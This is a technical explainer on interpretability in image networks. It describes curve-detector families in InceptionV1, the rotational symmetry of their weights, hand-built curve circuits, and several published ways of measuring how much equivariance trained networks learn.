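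A unit's tuning curve for orientation therefore has no fixed width. As explained earlier, wide tuning curves give a rounder loop in activation space than narrow ones do, so the loop should change shape as the radius changes. For a full circle, the loop must shrink to a point because rotating a circle doesn't change the image. We would expect the activations for these drawings to form a surface with two intrinsic dimensions. The orientation loop at any one radius is a slice of that surface.

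The triangles also had a wispy texture. Changes in orientation or radius that were barely visible in the drawing could shift the response by several standard deviations. The researchers took this to mean that the units are fragile, and found the same problem in other families as early as the Gabor filters in the second layer. They expected the units to be even more fragile across the full space of possible images, where far more than two properties can change.

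The bell-shaped tuning curves describe how the units respond to large rotations, but the heatmaps show that the response can be rough over small ones. So the path through activation space is continuous but not always smooth, and two almost identical curves can be further apart on it than the tuning curves suggest.

The drawings gave better evidence that the units generalise. The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and still responded when the researchers filled in the shapes or changed their colours. They are not completely invariant to colour, though. The images optimised to activate them have opposite hues on either side of the curve, and Olah and colleagues report that the units respond slightly more when the two sides differ in colour.

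### Curves or just edges?

The units tolerate such a wide range of radii that they respond partially even to straight edges, which we can think of as curves of infinite radius. They might therefore detect any shape with an edge in the right orientation. The researchers couldn't draw every shape, so they tested angles, each made of two straight lines meeting at a corner.

The heatmaps partly matched the prediction that a unit needs only a suitable edge. An angle activated the unit when either of its lines matched the tangent of the unit's preferred curve, which produced two thin bands, one for each line. But the response was strongest where the bands met, which is where the angle as a whole looked most like the preferred curve.

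The researchers then drew a series of shapes changing gradually from angles into curves. The peak response increased with each step towards a curve, and the gap between the two bands filled in to form the triangle from the earlier heatmaps. So the units respond somewhat to a single edge, but they respond most when the edge bends smoothly in the right direction. This experiment is probably the clearest evidence that "curve detector" is a better name than "edge detector". It also explains many of the weak activations in photographs, because a straight edge or a corner matches part of a curve.

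It is unclear why the units respond slightly more when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, a preference the researchers call *combing*. They saw it in many networks, including ones trained on photographs of places. Combing might be useful, because real curves often have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. It might also be a side effect of the way the network builds the detectors. The researchers didn't favour either explanation. Combing means that the units detect something slightly more specific than a curve, not that they have a separate second function.

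### Radial tuning curves, echoes and gaps

Heatmaps for ten units take up a lot of space, so the researchers devised a compact plot, the *radial tuning curve*. Direction from the centre shows the orientation of the drawn curve, and distance from the centre shows how strongly the unit responds. A unit that responds to one range of orientations appears as a single petal, and the petals of a complete family cover the full circle.

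The researchers used these plots to compare the curve detectors in four successive layers of InceptionV1. The third convolutional layer has two types, one for small nested arcs and another for edges with short lines sticking out of them. Both respond to one range of orientations and, more weakly, to the range 180° away. The researchers call these weaker responses *echoes*. The detectors in 3a look more like ordinary curve detectors but still have echoes, while those in 3b have none. The weights between 3a and 3b help explain how the echoes disappear.

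An echo at 180° makes geometrical sense because turning an arc through half a circle reverses its bend but leaves the tangent at its midpoint in the same orientation. A detector that depends mostly on the edge's orientation will therefore respond to both versions. The two versions also look more alike as the arc flattens, and they are identical for a straight line, so no detector could separate opposite orientations for the flattest curves.

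Echoes change the geometry too. Take the earlier example of ten units with narrow tent-shaped tuning curves, and give each unit an echo of height e at the opposite orientation. A curve at 36° now produces an output of 1 in the unit for 36° and e in the unit for 216°, while a curve at 216° produces the reverse. The distance between the two activation vectors is

√2 × (1 − e)

The distance between opposite sides of the ring is about 1.41 with no echo and about 1.13 with an echo of 0.2. Echoes therefore bring opposite sides closer together, and removing the echoes between 3a and 3b makes opposite curves easier to distinguish.

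In 4a, the last of the four layers, the plots are harder to interpret. The unit 4a:406 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responds, for no obvious reason, at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so the researchers preferred to call it a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions, though they acknowledged that this was a judgement call. A radial plot only shows how a unit responds to the shapes tested, and flat drawings of curves were not suited to testing this unit.

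The plot for 3b has clean petals but two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. This is hard to reconcile with Olah and colleagues' statement that the units tile the full 360°. The researchers partly explain this by saying that 3b also contains *double-curve detectors*, which each respond to curves at two orientations and help to fill the gaps.

Double-curve detectors only partly make up for the gaps. As in the earlier example with two tents missing, if all ten curve detectors failed to respond in both gaps, their outputs could not distinguish a curve in one gap from a curve in the other. A double-curve detector that responded in both gaps would show that a curve was present, but the network would need other units to determine its orientation. The ten units cover nearly the full circle, and the layer may cover all of it. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton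 repeated the tests on directions from sparse autoencoders and found curve features that fill several of the gaps.

### Beyond ten units

All these controlled tests used InceptionV1. Curve detectors also appear in other networks, but the evidence for that came mostly from inspection. Kim and colleagues later made radial tuning curves for curve features in vision transformers, using artificial images of curves at various angles and curvatures. For each angle, they plotted the strongest response to any image with that angle. These plots clearly show which orientation activates a feature, but they can't reveal the kind of fragility that appeared in the heatmaps, because taking the maximum discards the weaker responses.

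The tests also examined only ten of the 480 units in 3b, one at a time. Drawn curves must affect the double-curve detectors too, and probably the units for circles, spirals and boundaries, so the layer may represent orientation through combinations of all of them. Tuning curves for single units can't show how many dimensions of activation space this representation uses. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that the known curve detectors all read from one continuous curve manifold. The 2020 results don't establish this, but they are compatible with it, since we would expect overlapping bell-shaped tuning curves from units that each respond to one stretch of a ring.

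No number of test images could rule out a rare second trigger for a curve detector. Olah and colleagues concede this, but they think any such trigger must be uncommon or produce only weak responses. They are confident partly because the weights show how the network computes the response. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built artificial curve detectors by hand that approximate the natural ones across the same range of drawn curves.

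## Families in the weights: how rotated copies are built and used

If the ten curve detectors in 3b are rotated copies of one detector, the weights that produce their responses should be rotated copies too. The Circuits researchers checked this for several families by examining the weights directly, and that work led to the hand-built curve detectors.

### A weight depends on the relation between two units

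The weight from unit a to unit b determines how strongly a's output raises or lowers b's. Let T be a transformation, such as a quarter turn, that takes each unit to the family member for the transformed feature. Olah and colleagues write the symmetry as

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

The weight between two curve detectors in successive layers must depend only on the angle between the orientations they prefer. The weight from the 0° detector in one layer to the 0° detector in the next must therefore equal the weight from 90° to 90°. The weight from 0° to 90° can be different, but it must equal the weight from 90° to 180°.

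In an image network, a small grid of weights connects each pair of units, with one weight for each relative position. Rotating the units means rotating the grid too. A square grid lines up with itself only after quarter turns, so for detectors 36° apart the equation can hold only approximately.

Symmetric weights pass equivariance from layer to layer. If rotating the image shifts the earlier layer's outputs to the next family members, each unit in the later layer sums the same terms that its neighbour summed before the rotation, so the later outputs shift too. The ReLU preserves the shift because it acts on each unit separately.

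The reverse inference, from symmetric behaviour to symmetric weights, is harder. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, prove that if a whole network is equivariant, some choice of parameters gives the same function with every layer equivariant. The proof assumes that the parameters are identifiable, which roughly means that the function determines them up to harmless changes such as reordering the units. The theorem doesn't guarantee symmetric weights in InceptionV1, because the network as a whole isn't exactly equivariant to rotation.

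### Making oriented units from unoriented ones

The network could build high-low frequency detectors from already oriented units, or by placing unoriented detectors for fine and coarse textures on opposite sides. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* uses the weights from the third convolutional layer to 3a to determine which it does.

Most of the strong weights into unit 3a:110, a high-low frequency detector, came from two groups of earlier units. One group excited it on the left and inhibited it on the right, and the other did the reverse. The same two groups provided input to all the other high-low frequency detectors, with the spatial pattern rotated to a different angle.

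The researchers then summarised the weights with a form of non-negative matrix factorization, which separated *which* earlier units contribute from *where* they contribute. In tests on artificial patterns, one of the two resulting combinations of earlier units responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones. Rotating the patterns had little effect on either.

We can write a simplified detector for "fine on the left, coarse on the right" using the high-frequency signal h and the low-frequency signal l on each side:

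response = (h_left − h_right) + (l_right − l_left)

If each signal is 1 where its texture is present and 0 elsewhere, the preferred image gives 2 and its mirror image gives −2. A uniform fine texture gives 0, because its two sides cancel. The next member of the family uses the same two signals but rotates the line that separates them. Olah and colleagues call this an *invariant→equivariant* circuit.

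The optimised images oddly show only greens and magentas on the high-frequency side. The weights suggest that this is because the high-frequency combination responds slightly to those colours.

InceptionV1's design may make this result look cleaner. The network squeezes the third layer's outputs into a few channels before combining them across positions, which is much like the factorization itself. But the researchers found similar pairs of factors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and report that the pattern doesn't depend on this bottleneck. One unit fits the pattern less well because it detects contrasts in texture and so already has a spatial structure, but it seems to contribute as another high-frequency detector.

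### Adding the copies together

An *equivariant→invariant* circuit does the opposite. One example builds a centre-surround detector from colour-contrast detectors. Suppose the centre-surround unit responds to a green spot surrounded by purple. At the spot's right edge, green is on the left and purple on the right, so the unit has a positive weight there to the contrast detector for that arrangement. At the top edge, purple is above green, so the positive weight is to a contrast detector rotated by 90°.

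Rotating the image about the spot's centre moves each contrast detector's output to the next detector, at the next position around the edge. The weight there is the same, so the total doesn't change. In this circuit, many rotated inputs connect to one unoriented output. Olah and colleagues point out that this is the transpose of the high-low frequency pattern, in which one unoriented input connects to many rotated outputs.

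Curve detectors combine into circle detectors in the same way, at several sizes in successive layers. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) checks this with a different method. It removes weights from a network while preserving one circle detector's responses to chosen images, which leaves the part of the circuit that those responses depend on. Arcs at different rotations depended on separate sets of weights, but arcs at the same rotation and different sizes shared one, as we would expect if the unit adds up oriented arcs. For another unit, which responds to both terriers and metal cylinders, random halves of the images gave largely the same circuit, so the method doesn't split circuits regardless of the images.

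Dog-head detectors follow the same principle, with reflection instead of rotation. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, that inhibit each other over three layers and then feed units that respond to both. The researchers were surprised that the network kept the two directions separate, because it could have detected any jumble of eyes, fur and snout regardless of direction.

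Olah (2020) reports in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that when researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks from this circuit, InceptionV1 misclassified animals facing right. This is stronger evidence than the weights alone, because it shows that the classification depends on that member of the family.

### Passing orientation to the next layer

In an *equivariant→equivariant* circuit, both layers contain a family. InceptionV1 builds the curve detectors in 3b mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in 3a. The positive weights from an early curve detector to a late one of the same orientation form an arc in the 5×5 grid. The late detector therefore responds to a short piece of suitable curve at each point along a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. If the orientations are similar but not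 identical, the positive weights are often stronger on the side where the two curves align better.

A ring of four orientations, 90° apart, shows what this wiring does. We can leave out position and give each late detector a weight of 1 from the same orientation, −1 from the opposite one and 0 from the other two. Listed by relative angle, the weights are (1, 0, −1, 0). If x(θ) is the output of the early detector for orientation θ, the late detector's value before the ReLU is

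y(θ) = x(θ) − x(θ + 180°)

| Early detectors at 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | Late detectors before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, −1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, −1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0.3, 0) | (0.7, 0, −0.7, 0) | (0.7, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

The second row is the first row rotated by a quarter turn, and its output is rotated by the same amount. The third row includes an echo, the weaker response that detectors in 3a give to the opposite orientation. Inhibition between opposite orientations makes the echo negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, so only one peak remains.

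The ring also explains why a curve at the wrong orientation suppresses a detector more than an image with no curve does. A curve at 180° gives the 0° detector a value of −1, while an empty image gives 0. The real inhibition must cover a wider range of orientations than it does in the ring, because photographs with curves only a little more than 45° off could also produce strongly negative values.

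A threshold could also remove the echo. If we subtract 0.3 from every early output and apply the ReLU, (1, 0, 0.3, 0) again becomes (0.7, 0, 0, 0). The two mechanisms differ when the input is stronger. If the early outputs double to (2, 0, 0.6, 0), the threshold leaves an echo, giving (1.7, 0, 0.3, 0), while opposite inhibition still removes it, giving (1.4, 0, 0, 0). The measured weights contain the inhibition, so it is a plausible reason for the clean responses in 3b. Researchers could test this directly by setting those weights to zero and checking whether the echoes return.

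*Zoom In* summarizes the circuit as curve detectors excited by others with similar orientations, but much of the circuit's behavior depends on inhibition. The conference abstract *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* argues that accounts of features as sums of parts are incomplete for this reason, and notes that about half of the weights in a typical deep network are negative. In the ring, positive weights alone could not remove the echo without a threshold.

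The last row of the table shows where the ring is too simple. A straight edge could activate two opposite early detectors equally, and the ring would then give no response. Real curve detectors respond partially to straight edges, probably in part because they have positive weights from line detectors, which the ring leaves out.

Changing the sign of one weight gives a different kind of family. With weights (1, 0, 1, 0), opposite orientations add up instead of cancelling:

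y(θ) = x(θ) + x(θ + 180°)

Boundary detectors in layer 3b use high-low frequency detectors, and their responses roughly repeat when the pattern is rotated by half a turn. For example, 3b:345 detects vertical boundaries and responds strongly to a change of frequency across a vertical line, whichever side has the finer pattern. This makes sense because an object's boundary is in the same place whether the object or the background is in focus. Of the 20 units in 3b with the largest total weights from high-low frequency detectors, eight help detect boundaries.

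Hue families have a similar arrangement on the colour wheel. Earlier detectors for the same hue excite a centre-surround detector, and those for slightly different hues inhibit it. In early layers, detectors for very different hues also inhibit it. In later layers, their weights are close to zero, apparently because the network has already separated those colours.

Some circuits keep one kind of variation and discard another. A horizontal line detector is excited by colour contrasts across the line, whatever their hues, and inhibited by contrasts along it. The circuit is equivariant to rotation but invariant to hue.

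### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

If researchers have understood the algorithm correctly, they should be able to implement it by hand. *Curve Circuits* describes a network with hand-set weights that uses the same sequence of families found in InceptionV1. Gabor filters combine into early line detectors, then into detectors for lines and simple curves, and finally into curve detectors. At each step, a unit has positive weights from units that detect shapes lying along the tangent of its own shape, as in the circuit from 3a to 3b.

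Olah describes this as a "clean room" reimplementation because the researchers worked from their understanding of the algorithm instead of copying the learned weights. A small Python program set the weights for hundreds of units across five layers. The program could be small because every family repeats one template at different angles. The whole curve circuit has around 50,000 parameters, which would be impractical to choose one at a time.

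The hand-built detectors respond to drawn curves approximately as the learned ones do, so the algorithm is enough to produce the main pattern of responses, including the tolerance for different radii. The learned detectors may also use other mechanisms, and they are robust to changes of colour and texture, while the hand-built copies are not.

That difference matters because InceptionV1 classifies photographs, not line drawings. A more demanding test would replace the ten learned detectors in InceptionV1 with the hand-built ones and measure how much classification accuracy remains. Agreement on drawn curves can't predict the result because later layers may rely on the parts of the response that the hand-built detectors lack.

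### Networks with the symmetry built in

An ordinary convolutional network already enforces one version of the weight equation. The weight between two units at different positions depends only on their relative position, so shifting both positions by the same amount leaves it unchanged:

W(x₁, y₁, a → x₂, y₂, b) = W(x₁ + Δx, y₁ + Δy, a → x₂ + Δx, y₂ + Δy, b)

When researchers train a fully connected network on images, its first layer learns the same Gabor filters separately at many positions. Convolution removes the need for these copies by using the same weights at every position. *Group convolution* extends this weight sharing to other transformations, such as rotation, by forcing two pairs of units to have equal weights whenever the same transformation relates the units in each pair. The symmetry that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1 is approximately the one that group convolution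 would impose.

To compare built-in rotated copies with the families InceptionV1 learned on its own, researchers trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 on the same ImageNet photographs. They forced half of its units to have 16 rotated copies, 22.5° apart, and the other half to be invariant to rotation. In layer 3b, they found counterparts of several InceptionV1 families, including detectors for curves, object boundaries, sharp bumps called divots, and fur parting in a particular direction.

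This network's design guarantees rotated copies, so their existence isn't evidence of anything. But the design doesn't determine which features the copies detect. Curves and boundaries appeared in this network too, which the researchers reasonably count as a successful prediction. However, they matched the families by eye, so the result shares a weakness with the original groupings.

The network's accuracy was "abysmal", which the researchers attributed to not having tuned it. Too much symmetry could be another cause. Romero and Lohit explain in *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data* that group-convolutional networks generalise better when the data have the chosen symmetry but perform worse when the data lack it. Often the data contain only part of a group, such as rotations of up to 90° either way. Photographs mostly show animals and objects upright, so a network forced to treat all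 16 rotations alike may lose useful information. We can't tell from one untuned network how much each cause contributed.

### What the weights add, and where the symmetry fails

Unlike a set of test images, the weights cover every input that a unit receives. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights that curve detectors also respond to something other than curves. This is better evidence against a hidden trigger than more drawings would be, but it isn't conclusive, because each curve detector also has many small weights that the researchers don't understand. A hundred inputs with weights of 0.02 would count as much as one with a weight of 2 if they were all equally active at once.

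The published weights are also approximate because, as with attribution, they leave out the ReLU between two successive steps. For connections that skip a whole layer, the researchers also removed the ReLUs. They accept that this doesn't closely model the network's behaviour, though it gives a reasonable idea of which units would influence which.

Weights may also help explain why a detector has a strange preference. Curve detectors slightly prefer curves with short perpendicular lines, an effect called combing. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) suggests a shortcut as one of several possible explanations. A curve detector needs to reject repeating textures, which it seems to do partly by weakly inhibiting lines parallel to the curve. In the second layer, perpendicular lines already inhibit edge detectors, so exciting the curve detector with perpendicular lines may have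 a similar effect without extra units.

The weights show that later layers treat members of a family differently depending on their orientation. The circuit from early to late curves is therefore some evidence that the network uses the position on the loop of activations, which the loop alone could not show. The number of dimensions the loop occupies can't be determined from the circuit, because it also depends on how strongly the units respond to real images.

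The symmetry is less tidy than the examples suggest. For the circuit between curve families, Olah and colleagues chose four late detectors with clean weights and even spacing, but the full family of ten is less regular. A unit can also be wired slightly differently from the rest of its family or have a small exception of its own, so someone who studies one member and assumes the others match could miss these differences.

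These circuits also omit features that appear only as combinations of units, such as the extra curve features in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. *Zoom In* defines the weight between two such combinations, n₁ and n₂, as n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where W is the matrix of weights between the layers. Researchers could therefore test the same symmetry equation on the larger family, which includes these combinations.

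## How much symmetry trained networks learn, and where it comes from

Researchers noticed the families described so far by looking at individual units, and often chose the cleanest examples to study, so it's unclear how typical those families are within a layer or across networks. Other researchers have scored the symmetry of whole layers, and one study scored hundreds of models. The scores don't all measure the same thing, and some would miss a perfect family of curve detectors.

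### Predicting the features of a transformed image

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, tried to predict a network's response to a transformed image from its response to the original. If φ(x) is the list of activations for image x, and g is a transformation such as a quarter turn, they looked for a map M_g such that

φ(gx) ≈ M_g φ(x)

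for every image. Some such map always exists if φ loses no information, because we can recover the image from its activations, rotate it and compute the activations again. The existence of a map therefore tells us little. Lenc and Vedaldi required M_g to be simple: linear apart from an added constant, and the same for all images.

They tested the five convolutional layers of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. At each layer they inserted the map M_g into the network, fed in transformed photographs and trained the map to restore the correct classifications. AlexNet's error on the original photographs was 43%.

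| Layer with the map | Error, left-right flip | Error, upside-down flip | Error, quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44% | 75% | 75% |
| First | 43% | 43% | 44% |
| Third | 45% | 46% | 47% |
| Fifth | 44% | 51% | 53% |

In AlexNet, a linear map in the first layer undoes nearly all the damage from rotating the image a quarter turn, and one in the fifth layer undoes about two-thirds. Left-right flips need no map because they do little damage. By Lenc and Vedaldi's count, the share of channels approximately invariant to these flips rises from 54% in the first layer to over 99% in the fifth. For quarter turns, the share falls from 44% to 22%, though not steadily.

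If a layer consisted of perfect families, M_g would only need to move positions and swap units, so each output would depend on one input. For upside-down flips, Lenc and Vedaldi fitted maps directly to the features, and the best setting for the early layers used 25 inputs per output. Early features therefore change in a simple way, but one that involves more than moving positions and swapping units.

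From the third layer onwards, maps trained to restore the classifications were much better at this than maps fitted to the features, but they reproduced the features less accurately. So the errors in the table may partly measure how well an extra trained layer can repair the network rather than how regular its features were.

### Small transformations across 410 models

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured what happens as an image just begins to move. Let g_t be a rotation by a small angle t. They rotate the input, undo the rotation on the output, and take the rate of change at t = 0:

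Lf(x) = d/dt [g_t⁻¹ f(g_t x)]

If f is equivariant, the two rotations cancel and the derivative is zero. The *local equivariance error* is the squared length of Lf(x), divided by the number of outputs and averaged over images.

This derivative obeys a chain rule. For a layer f that follows a layer h,

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J · (Lh)(x)

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f at h(x). The total error is the new error from f plus the error from h, which f may amplify or shrink. Gruver and colleagues could therefore trace a network's error to particular layers. They attributed most of it to *aliasing*. A grid of pixels can hold only patterns above a certain size, and a finer pattern appears on the grid as a false coarse one, which moves by the wrong amount when the image moves. Downsampling causes aliasing, and so do functions such as the ReLU, because their sharp corners create fine detail.

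Across 410 pretrained classifiers, more accurate models had lower translation error. Convolutional networks did no better than vision transformers of similar accuracy, although convolution has translation symmetry built in. Larger models, more data and better training recipes reduced the error more than BlurPool did, a layer designed to prevent aliasing. In a separate test, a pretrained transformer fine-tuned on randomly rotated digits had a classification error of 1.14%. A group-convolutional network, which has rotated copies of its filters built in, had 2.28%, and the best specialised network had 0.68%.

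These comparisons measure *invariance*. A classifier outputs class scores, which shouldn't change when an image moves slightly, so the 410 error values show how stable those scores are. A model's scores could be very stable whether or not its layers contained families.

Inside a network, the measure can report an error where there is none. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) points out that Gruver and colleagues assume that rotating the image only rotates each channel's map of outputs and never moves activity between channels. At one position, the earlier code (cos θ, sin θ) changes at the rate (−sin θ, cos θ) as the stimulus turns. This rate always has length 1, so the local equivariance error is 1²/2 = 0.5 (with angles in radians), even though the code is exactly equivariant. A curve family would also count as an error, because its activity moves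 from channel to channel.

### Invariance without equivariant layers

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, used larger steps. Their G-empirical equivariance deviation, or G-EED, averages a distance m over a set of images D and a group of transformations G:

E(f, G) = 1/(|D||G|) × Σ m(f(gx), g f̂(x))

Here f̂(x) is the average output over the transformations that should leave the output unchanged. If the output should be fully invariant, f̂(x) averages over all of G. If every transformation should change the output in its own way, f̂(x) is just f(x). The researchers can choose an m that suits the layer, for example cosine similarity for channels or a distance between probability distributions for class predictions.

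Kvinge and colleagues trained ten ordinary convolutional networks and ten with built-in rotation symmetry on rotated digits. All exceeded 98% accuracy. In the ordinary networks, the final features and predictions became more invariant during training, but the equivariance of individual layers barely changed after a small early jump. The researchers concluded that these networks reach invariance in their last layers by some mechanism other than layer-by-layer equivariance.

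That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. In the ordinary networks, the score for individual layers compares each channel only with itself, so it can't detect rotated copies in different channels. Kvinge and colleagues limit their claim to this simple kind of equivariance. They also define G-EED so that larger values mean less equivariance, but when they discuss the channel scores, they treat larger values as meaning more. We have to take this second interpretation on trust.

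Networks with random weights made more invariant predictions than trained ones, apparently because they hardly responded to the input at all, so invariance alone doesn't show that a network has learned a symmetry. The training task also mattered. Among four networks based on ResNet, SimCLR was the most invariant to left-right reflection. SimCLR is *self-supervised*, meaning it is trained without category labels. It uses a *contrastive loss*, which rewards features that are similar for an image and its altered copies, including reflections, and different for other images. DINO, which is also self-supervised but doesn't use a contrastive loss, was less invariant than SimCLR. Whether DINO was more invariant than the two networks trained with labels depended on the choice of m.

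### Looking for the matching unit

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, took their inspiration from the hand-sorted families and looked for rotated copies automatically. For each unit c, they find the unit c′ whose output on the original image, once rotated, best matches c's output on the rotated image:

score of c = max over c′ of S(f(gx)_c, g f(x)_c′)

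S is the correlation between two maps of outputs. A curve detector scores well if the layer contains a rotated copy of it. A symmetric unit, such as a detector for round spots, also scores well because rotating it leaves it unchanged. Bruintjes and colleagues therefore report a separate invariance score, which compares each unit only with itself.

Researchers trained a small seven-layer network on three sets of digits: upright digits, digits with random quarter turns and labels that ignored the rotation, and digits with the same turns and labels that included the rotation. In the early and middle layers, equivariance was much higher than invariance, so the network had rotated versions of features in different channels. The three datasets gave nearly the same scores until late in the network, so these copies didn't come from rotating the training images. Even an upright digit contains strokes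 at several angles, so the network may need rotated detectors anyway.

For quarter turns, equivariance was also higher than invariance in the early parts of six pretrained ImageNet models: four convolutional networks, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (an architecture with neither convolution nor attention). This is some of the best evidence that rotated copies are common, because nobody selected the units. But taking the best match among hundreds of channels produces some similarity by chance, which a comparison with untrained networks of the same width would measure.

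Their three main findings about causes are narrower than they first appear:

- *Data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of images to the training data, increased translation equivariance if it used random crops or RandAugment (a random mixture of alterations). Horizontal flips and CutMix (pasting part of one image into another) had no clear benefit.
- *Capacity* had the opposite effect. Wider versions of the same network had less translation equivariance in their intermediate layers, though similar invariance at the end.
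- *Architecture* mattered for both translation and rotation. Convolutional networks had more equivariance than the transformer and the MLP-Mixer in their intermediate layers.

The augmentation experiments measured only translation, for which equivariance and invariance were equal. The networks had not learned separate channels for shifted versions of a feature, so those results provide little evidence about families. Bruintjes and colleagues suggest that narrow networks learn more equivariance because they need an efficient code. This is plausible, but the capacity experiment also measured only translation.

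The architecture result is consistent with the Lie derivative study, which mainly compared outputs. Bruintjes and colleagues found that the vision transformer had the most rotation equivariance of the six models after its final pooling step, despite having little in its intermediate layers. Across the six models, accuracy correlated somewhat with translation equivariance in the early and middle layers, but only slightly with rotation equivariance before pooling. Six models are too few to be confident in either result.

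### Measurements since 2025

Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, distinguish information a network has lost from information it has stored differently. Their equivariance score measures how well combinations of positions in the original feature maps correlate with combinations in the transformed ones. Their invariance score is high only if the combinations are also the same. In a ResNet-18 image classifier, equivariance to small rotations, shifts and changes of size fell with depth from about 0.95, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Both scores settled within ten passes through the training data.

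Lin and colleagues then added the same transformations to the training images. In the deepest layer, equivariance rose from about 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41, so a network can gain both at once. They also report that vision transformers behave differently from convolutional networks, with MLP-Mixers in between.

Schlesinger and colleagues avoid assuming how a transformation acts on the features. They take the matrix K of inner products between the activation vectors of many images and the matrix K′ for rotated copies of the same images, centre both, and compute

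CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ × ‖K′‖)

CKA stands for centered kernel alignment, and it is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices. If rotating the image permutes the units, or rotates the activation vectors in any other way, the inner products stay the same and CKA is 1. A lower value rules out exact equivariance of this kind, but a value of 1 doesn't prove it. They tested this on *point clouds*, which are sets of points in space:

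| Model | Local equivariance error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary, trained with rotations | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| Ordinary, trained without rotations | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Ordinary, untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

The local error, scaled here by the size of the features, is highest for the exactly equivariant model and lowest for the untrained one, although lower values should mean more equivariance. The untrained model's features barely respond to its input, much like those of the random networks in the G-EED study. CKA ranks the models in the expected order. Schlesinger and colleagues also found that Lin and colleagues' score misses changes that mix channels.

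In their broader tests, which included convolutional networks and vision transformers, training with rotations increased the CKA of the final layer on most tasks. Colourising images was an exception, perhaps because it depends more on texture than on position. They trained these models for the study, so the results may not carry over to large pretrained ones. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) reports similar results for ordinary transformers trained on three-dimensional shapes. With augmentation, their equivariance errors were mostly low, including on data unlike the training set.

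*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares the features of images before and after rotation in widely used pretrained models. It covers CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, the self-supervised DINOv2, and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. In all of them, similarity falls as the angle grows, most steeply in DINOv2. The features are therefore not invariant, but they could still be equivariant. In the two-unit code, for example, the cosine similarity between the original and rotated vectors is cos α for a turn of α, which falls to −1 at 180° even though the code loses no information. DINOv2's steep fall could mean that it keeps more information about orientation than the others, or that rotation disrupts it more.

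The test images can also have their own symmetries. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) describes an experiment with 360 rotations of one handwritten Japanese character, which has fewer symmetries than a numeral such as 0. Bruintjes and colleagues removed the digits 0, 1, 6 and 8 for a similar reason.

### What a score can show about a family

Schlesinger and colleagues' simplest test shows that a single filter can get a perfect symmetry score without a family of rotated copies. They applied the Sobel-X filter, which responds to changes in brightness from left to right, to every 4×4 image of black and white pixels. They measured how much information the outputs for the original and rotated images shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 180° the score was 1, because turning the image by half a turn reverses the sign of the output, so each output determines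 the other. At 90° the score was only 0.20, because there was no second filter rotated by 90°.

The same problem arises with the earlier codes for an angle. Suppose all orientations are equally common and we turn the image by 90°. We can ask whether an exact linear map exists, and what Bruintjes and colleagues' score would be, counting negative correlations as zero. The tents are narrow, reaching 36° on either side.

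| Code | Exact linear map? | Best-match score | Family? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos θ and sin θ | yes | 0.50 | no |
| Four tents, 90° apart | yes | 1.00 | yes |
| Four tents with one missing | no | 0.67 | yes, with a gap |
| Ten tents, 36° apart | no | 0.67 | yes |

The missing tent lowers the score because one of the remaining three has no partner. The ten tents have no gap, but a 90° turn is two and a half steps of 36°, so each tent's rotated copy falls halfway between two others. With the wide tents, which reach 108° to either side, the score would be 0.93. InceptionV1's ten curve detectors could therefore score lower simply because of their spacing.

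The linear-map and CKA tests depend on how activation vectors are arranged, not on which units carry them, so they are closer to tests of a feature manifold. The best-match score is based on individual units, but it averages over a layer and can't show which units form a complete set. It would also miss a family whose members share units in superposition. Group crosscoders, dictionary models built to find rotated copies, address that case.

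### How one network adds two sizes together

None of these scores explains how a network turns copies into invariance. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, proposes a mechanism for size. ResNet18 consists of blocks, and each block adds its input to the result of its own processing:

output = ReLU(input + processed result)

The addition is channel by channel, so if an input channel detects a small version of a pattern and the same channel in the processed result detects a larger one, the output will respond to both. Adding rotated edge detectors to make a circle detector works on the same principle. The addition also makes detectors of different sizes in different layers useful, though they don't fit the usual definition of a family.

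Longon optimised a preferred image for each stage of a channel. To pass, a channel's processed result had to respond more strongly when the input's preferred image was enlarged. Its final output also had to respond about equally to the images preferred by the input and the processed result, with a ratio between 2/3 and 3/2. About 18% of channels passed in two middle blocks (23 and 46 channels), and few or none passed in the other blocks.

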